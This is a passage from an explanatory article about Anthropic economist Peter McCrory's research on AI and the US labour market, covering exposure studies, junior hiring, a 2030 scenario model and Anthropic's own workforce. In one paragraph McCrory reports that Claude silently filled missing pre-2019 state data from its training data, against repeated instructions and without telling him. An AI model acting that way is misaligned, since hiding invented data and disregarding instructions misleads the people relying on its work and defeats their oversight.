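Each change is measured from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to after it. The difference was slightly above zero but too small to distinguish from chance. The paper uses unemployment rather than job adverts because a person who can't find work is clearly worse off, while fewer adverts in one occupation may be offset by more in another.

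The comparison could detect a difference in unemployment of roughly one percentage point. A white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among the most exposed workers from 3% to 6% would be easy to see. But since the exposed group is a quarter of workers, AI could have added up to about a quarter of a point to the national unemployment rate without the study detecting it. Like McCrory's comparison of states under stay-at-home orders, the study would also miss any losses common to both groups.

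### Young workers

Massenkoff and McCrory did find a warning sign in the hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but that measure often misses new graduates who can't find a first job, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for them or because they have stopped looking. So they counted how many young people started a new job each month. The share starting one in an unexposed occupation held steady at around 2% a month, while the share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022.

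That result was barely statistically significant, and there was no similar drop among workers over 25. It agrees with research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%. Both findings show that young people are doing worse in exposed jobs, but neither establishes that AI is the reason. Some of those not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

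On *Odd Lots*, Joe Weisenthal raised another possible explanation, that employers had hired unusually many people for these roles in the 2021 boom, and McCrory agreed. That would make later hiring look weak even if AI had no effect, and using 2022 as the starting point would not fully remove the problem. McCrory added that a recent paper attributed the pattern to remote work, which is hard to rule out because jobs done on a computer are often both easy to do from home and highly exposed to AI. He also pointed out that the United States had gone through its largest labour market slowdown on record outside a recession, which is bad for anyone looking for a first job.

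Comparing occupations can't separate the three explanations. A better test would compare employers that differ in AI adoption but hired similarly in 2021 and have similar remote-work policies.

### Expertise in Claude Code

McCrory often describes AI as "skill-biased", meaning that it helps skilled workers more than others. One of his main sources is *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Zoe Hitzig, Massenkoff, Eva Lyubich, Shaoyi Zhang, Ryan Heller and McCrory. They analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knows exactly what a script must check can count as an expert without knowing how to program.

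Users made about 70% of decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of decisions about how to do it. Novices reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

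The study supports a narrower claim than "AI favours skilled workers". Most of the benefit came from being competent rather than expert, and a background in programming made little difference: in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The small gap favours people outside software, such as accountants, and may disadvantage programmers. The measures of expertise and success also overlap, because Claude judged both from the same transcript, and a user who gives precise instructions and confirms that the result works tends to score well on both. The study has no data on wages or hiring, so it can't show who gains in the labour market.

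### The July 2026 forecast and Amodei's warnings

McCrory brought these findings together in an essay on X in July 2026, writing that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one job opening for every unemployed person, and an update of the March comparison still showed no relative rise in unemployment in the most exposed jobs. He argued that no occupation in O*NET has all of its tasks done by Claude, and that people are still needed to direct complex work and catch mistakes. He forecast that unemployment would not be much higher by the following summer, "at least not because of AI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

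The last few words make the forecast harder to check. If unemployment rises by July 2027, the national rate alone won't show whether AI was the cause, so McCrory could still be right. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs would be the natural test, with the limits already described.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made far more alarming forecasts. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He softened his position in May 2026, suggesting that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he warned again of lasting job losses and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

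The two men disagree most clearly about the near term. Amodei's forecast allowed for mass unemployment at any time from May 2026 to May 2030, including the year to July 2027, in which McCrory expects no noticeable effect. They could both be right only if nearly all of the increase came after that year and before May 2030. Unemployment would have to rise by about six points to reach the bottom of Amodei's range.

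They also describe the technology differently, partly because McCrory's claim is about what AI does now. On *Odd Lots* he said it was not yet a general substitute for cognitive labour, "although perhaps that's the trajectory we're on." His essay allows that future models may replace more work, and that AI which automates research could speed up growth dramatically. Lichtenberg concludes that McCrory's data undermine the scale and timing of Amodei's original warning. The data do count against the early part of the warning, but they run only to mid-2026 and so provide little evidence about 2030.

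Anthropic has published both views. In a policy paper, the company cites Massenkoff and McCrory's study and also warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labour. In September 2026 it published scenarios for 2030, including one that combined 15% growth with mass unemployment (Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026)).

Outside evidence mostly supports McCrory's view of the present. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites Stanford researchers who found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI. It also reports that software engineering openings on the job site Indeed rose more than 18% in a year, while openings overall fell 4.3%. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, describes AI's overall effect on employment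 as small but identifies AI as a possible contributor to new graduates' struggles. Unemployment was 4.1% by the time of the Harvard forum in September.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used the Index's data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Like McCrory, the two Apollo Global Management economists found no detectable effect on employment. But they estimate that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023, with a decline of 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and no significant change among top earners. Because their method also compares more and less exposed occupations, other changes to those jobs after the pandemic could explain part of the result. If the result holds up, AI could be holding down some workers' pay without affecting the unemployment figures McCrory relies on.

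## Responsibilities as chief economist in 2026

McCrory's title changed during the summer of 2026. The hosts of *Odd Lots* introduced him as head of economics in June, according to The Transcript Desk, and Fortune (2026) still called him that in late July. His hosts at a Harvard talk on 23 September introduced him as Anthropic's chief economist. Anthropic does not appear to have announced the change, so it is unclear whether he was promoted or the company renamed his existing job.

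### The economics team

His team belongs to the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies and reports on AI's effects on society. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of public benefit, leads the Institute. On *Odd Lots*, he said it employs economists, social scientists, lawyers and weapons experts, and that part of its job is to argue "on behalf of the world" for studies the company might carry out.

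The economics team publishes the Economic Index, does its own research and funds what Anthropic calls "ambitious external research". Its studies now cover much more than Claude conversations. One estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for 0.3% of them. For another, the team set up a small market in which copies of Claude traded on people's behalf.

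McCrory also advises Anthropic on the effects of its own decisions. He told *Odd Lots* that this is normal work for an economist at a technology company, but that Anthropic's public-benefit mandate means his team also looks at effects on society. Clark said that if the team could measure how much a model speeds up work in a scientific field, Anthropic could give researchers in that field early access or more computing power, then check whether the field advanced faster. He described this as a goal they had discussed, not a policy. For now, he said, the economic data don't feed directly into the models, though they show where people find Claude weak or useful.

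McCrory has changed how he tests job candidates. Before Claude Code, an economist might have had to download data and run regressions by hand during a live assessment. He now wants to see whether candidates can direct a model through a messy problem and judge the quality of its work.

McCrory gave an example of the kind of mistake economists need to catch. When he asked Claude to collect data for a comparison of US states, it couldn't get the figures from before 2019, so it filled them in from its training data without telling him, even though he had told it several times not to do this. An economist who only looked at the finished regression might not have noticed. Anthropic's *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*, a job advertisement for the team, calls for skill with AI coding agents as well as programming languages.

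### Three scenarios for 2030

The advertised job involves building models of an economy that AI has transformed. The team published its first large model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026. It describes three paths for the US economy up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

Anton Korinek, the lead author, is an economist at the University of Virginia who had worked on the economics of advanced AI for years. In 2025 Anthropic named him to its Economic Advisory Council, a panel of ten outside economists. He took no pay so that he could stay independent, according to Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*. By September 2026 he was Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). The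 date and terms of that appointment do not appear to be public. It is also unclear how Charles "Chad" Jones joined the project. Anthropic credits him as one of the five people who developed the model, and the model's treatment of innovation follows a theory of growth he published in 1995.

The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version for the public, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient. It can help her draft discharge instructions, which is augmentation, and it might take over ordering supplies, which is automation. She may also gain new tasks, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed. Nurses do each of these tasks many times a day across the country, and some of them will use AI for it while others won't. The model therefore needs two numbers to work out how much AI does:

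share of work done with AI = share of work AI can affect × share of that work for which people use it

In the modest scenario both numbers are 20%, so people use AI for 4% of work. In the extreme scenario they are 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. The next step is the gain in productivity where people do use AI, about 35% in the modest scenario and 120% in the extreme one. In logarithms, as the model measures them, these are 0.30 and 0.80. A rough version of the calculation is

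gain in total factor productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × log gain

For the modest scenario this is 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.7%, the same as in the full model. For the extreme scenario it is about 14%, compared with 13.4% in the full model. GDP rises by more than this because firms respond by investing more. In the extreme scenario they have 56% more capital, including computing equipment, than they would without AI.

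To estimate unemployment, Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. About 62% are in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and only their work is directly exposed to AI. When AI automates some of that work, employers need fewer of these workers, and many have to look for jobs in the other group. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so the search takes time and unemployment rises.

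| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work automated | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
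| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI, because 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60% of the original one. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' losses would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

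The wage results depend heavily on the team's assumption about how easily the economy can add capital. If capital is much harder to add, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% below its path without AI instead of 9.7% above it. The split between lower pay and lost jobs is also uncertain. If wages were fully flexible, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI.

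McCrory helped originate the project, coordinated it with Korinek and Charles Yang, and co-wrote the paper, while Clark provided direction. One of the model's starting points, the 14% share of work that AI can affect in mid-2026, came from McCrory and Massenkoff's earlier measure of observed exposure.

Korinek and colleagues were less willing to rely on McCrory's estimate of time savings. Tamkin and McCrory's conversation data imply an average log gain of 1.6 per task. Korinek and colleagues start from 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and evidence from leading firms, and even their extreme scenario reaches only half of Tamkin and McCrory's figure by 2030.

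The model also leaves out how job losses reduce spending and put others out of work, so its unemployment figure for the extreme scenario could be too low. McCrory spent years measuring the same mechanism in the other direction in his stimulus research, where people spent new income and created work for others. The team acknowledges this omission, and says the model also excludes recessions, financial crises, advances in robotics and catastrophic risks from AI.

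Anthropic asked outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Emi Nakamura and David Romer, to comment on a draft. Nakamura and Romer had been on McCrory's dissertation committee. Anthropic has published some of the criticisms that the team has not yet resolved. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

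That last criticism matters most for the extreme scenario. Anthropic says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model has no mechanism for that. The team assumes that AI can affect half of all work by 2030. Faster research adds well under 1% to productivity in every scenario, because physical work still slows research down.

"These scenarios are not predetermined," McCrory said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), adding that the point of modelling them is to plan for them. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so his July forecast of little AI-related unemployment by mid-2027 could come true in any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains were growing, which should be better early signs than the unemployment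 rate.

### Anthropic's own workforce

In October the team published a study of its own employer, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), with Massenkoff and McCrory among the coauthors. The study found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of AI agents grew. It drew on hiring records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and 17 long interviews, according to a Chinese account, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

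Juniors made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In June, Clark had said only that some teams were hiring "slightly fewer" young people. Despite the smaller share, the number of junior technical employees has probably grown, because Anthropic had tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff had also tripled, the number of juniors would have doubled.

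The study has an advantage over comparisons between occupations because the team could ask managers to explain their hiring decisions. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. AI is therefore a likely cause, but a company growing this fast may also want experienced people to run its new teams.

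By August, the agents that employees direct themselves were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and 19 in the research division. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that three agents working for an hour count as three hours, so the ratio does not mean six times the output. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

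The evidence on output is better, and *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) summarises it in Korean. Engineers were submitting 5.1 times as many code changes each as in December 2025. The team compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters began adding far more code. Engineers later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the team acknowledges that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Someone might adopt agents because they are starting a big project, which would also lead them to write more code.

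Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy, but it is an unusual company. It makes Claude, has reorganised its work around it, and does a lot of programming, which is what people use Claude for most. Rapid growth also let Anthropic change its mix of staff through hiring, whereas a company that isn't growing would have to leave posts empty or dismiss people. The September 2025 Index report argued that firms may also need to gather scattered information before AI can do complex work for them.

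### The Harvard forum

On 23 September McCrory appeared at Harvard's Institute of Politics with Jason Furman. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that his team wants to test whether Anthropic can put into practice directed technical change, the idea that innovation can be steered, for example towards tools that complement workers rather than replace them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. He described the work as part of a wider effort to weigh the public benefit of the company's decisions against its commercial interests.

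Furman asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said both, because it would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant. This is a problem for the whole plan, because if Furman worked through an analysis with Claude, the Index would record augmentation but not the loss of the assistant's job. Anthropic could raise the share of augmentation in its products and still reduce the number of jobs. To test directed technical change properly, the team would need to know what happened to the people who worked with the user.

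McCrory also said he expected AI to widen inequality between workers, because its adopters are mainly higher-paid and higher-skilled. This is a reasonable reading of current use, but the pattern might not last. In the extreme version of his own scenarios, pay falls in cognitive occupations and rises by a third elsewhere. The workers most exposed to AI currently earn more than the rest, so this would narrow some pay gaps, even as income shifted from workers to the owners of capital.

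### Can a company economist be independent?

McCrory's position gives him access to data that outside economists can't get, which lets him do research such as matching Anthropic's hiring decisions to its logs of AI use or counting tasks across millions of private conversations. At Harvard, he said he aimed to produce research that is possible only inside Anthropic but belongs in the public domain, according to the transcript published by 赵. He added that the technology was changing too quickly to wait a year or two for a perfect study.

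The company also has a great deal to gain from his results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. Large productivity estimates help sell Claude, and a finding of few job losses may reassure customers and regulators. Even the study of junior hiring draws attention to how much work agents can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), that study came out shortly before an expected stock market listing, and outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its framing and the motives behind it.

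Bias is hard to detect from the results alone, because almost any result could suit Anthropic in some way. A more serious risk is that the company could withhold an unwelcome study and nobody outside would know. There is no known case of this.

Publishing the Index data is the strongest safeguard. Edlich and Slok used the data to estimate that wage growth had slowed in highly exposed occupations, a less comforting result than McCrory's own. But the public data are grouped, so outsiders can't check Claude's labels against the conversations, and they can't repeat the workforce study at all. Grants bring in outside researchers, though Anthropic still funds them. The outside reviewers of the scenarios could criticise the model freely, but they commented on a finished framework and did not choose what to study.

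McCrory has also published findings that conflict with Dario Amodei's warnings about jobs, which shows that he doesn't have to repeat the chief executive's views. This is a limited test of his independence, since a reassuring report about jobs is unlikely to hurt sales. Research that led Anthropic to give up revenue for the public's benefit would be more convincing. McCrory's advice on the company's own decisions could provide such an example, but Anthropic does not appear to have published any of it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever changed a decision.
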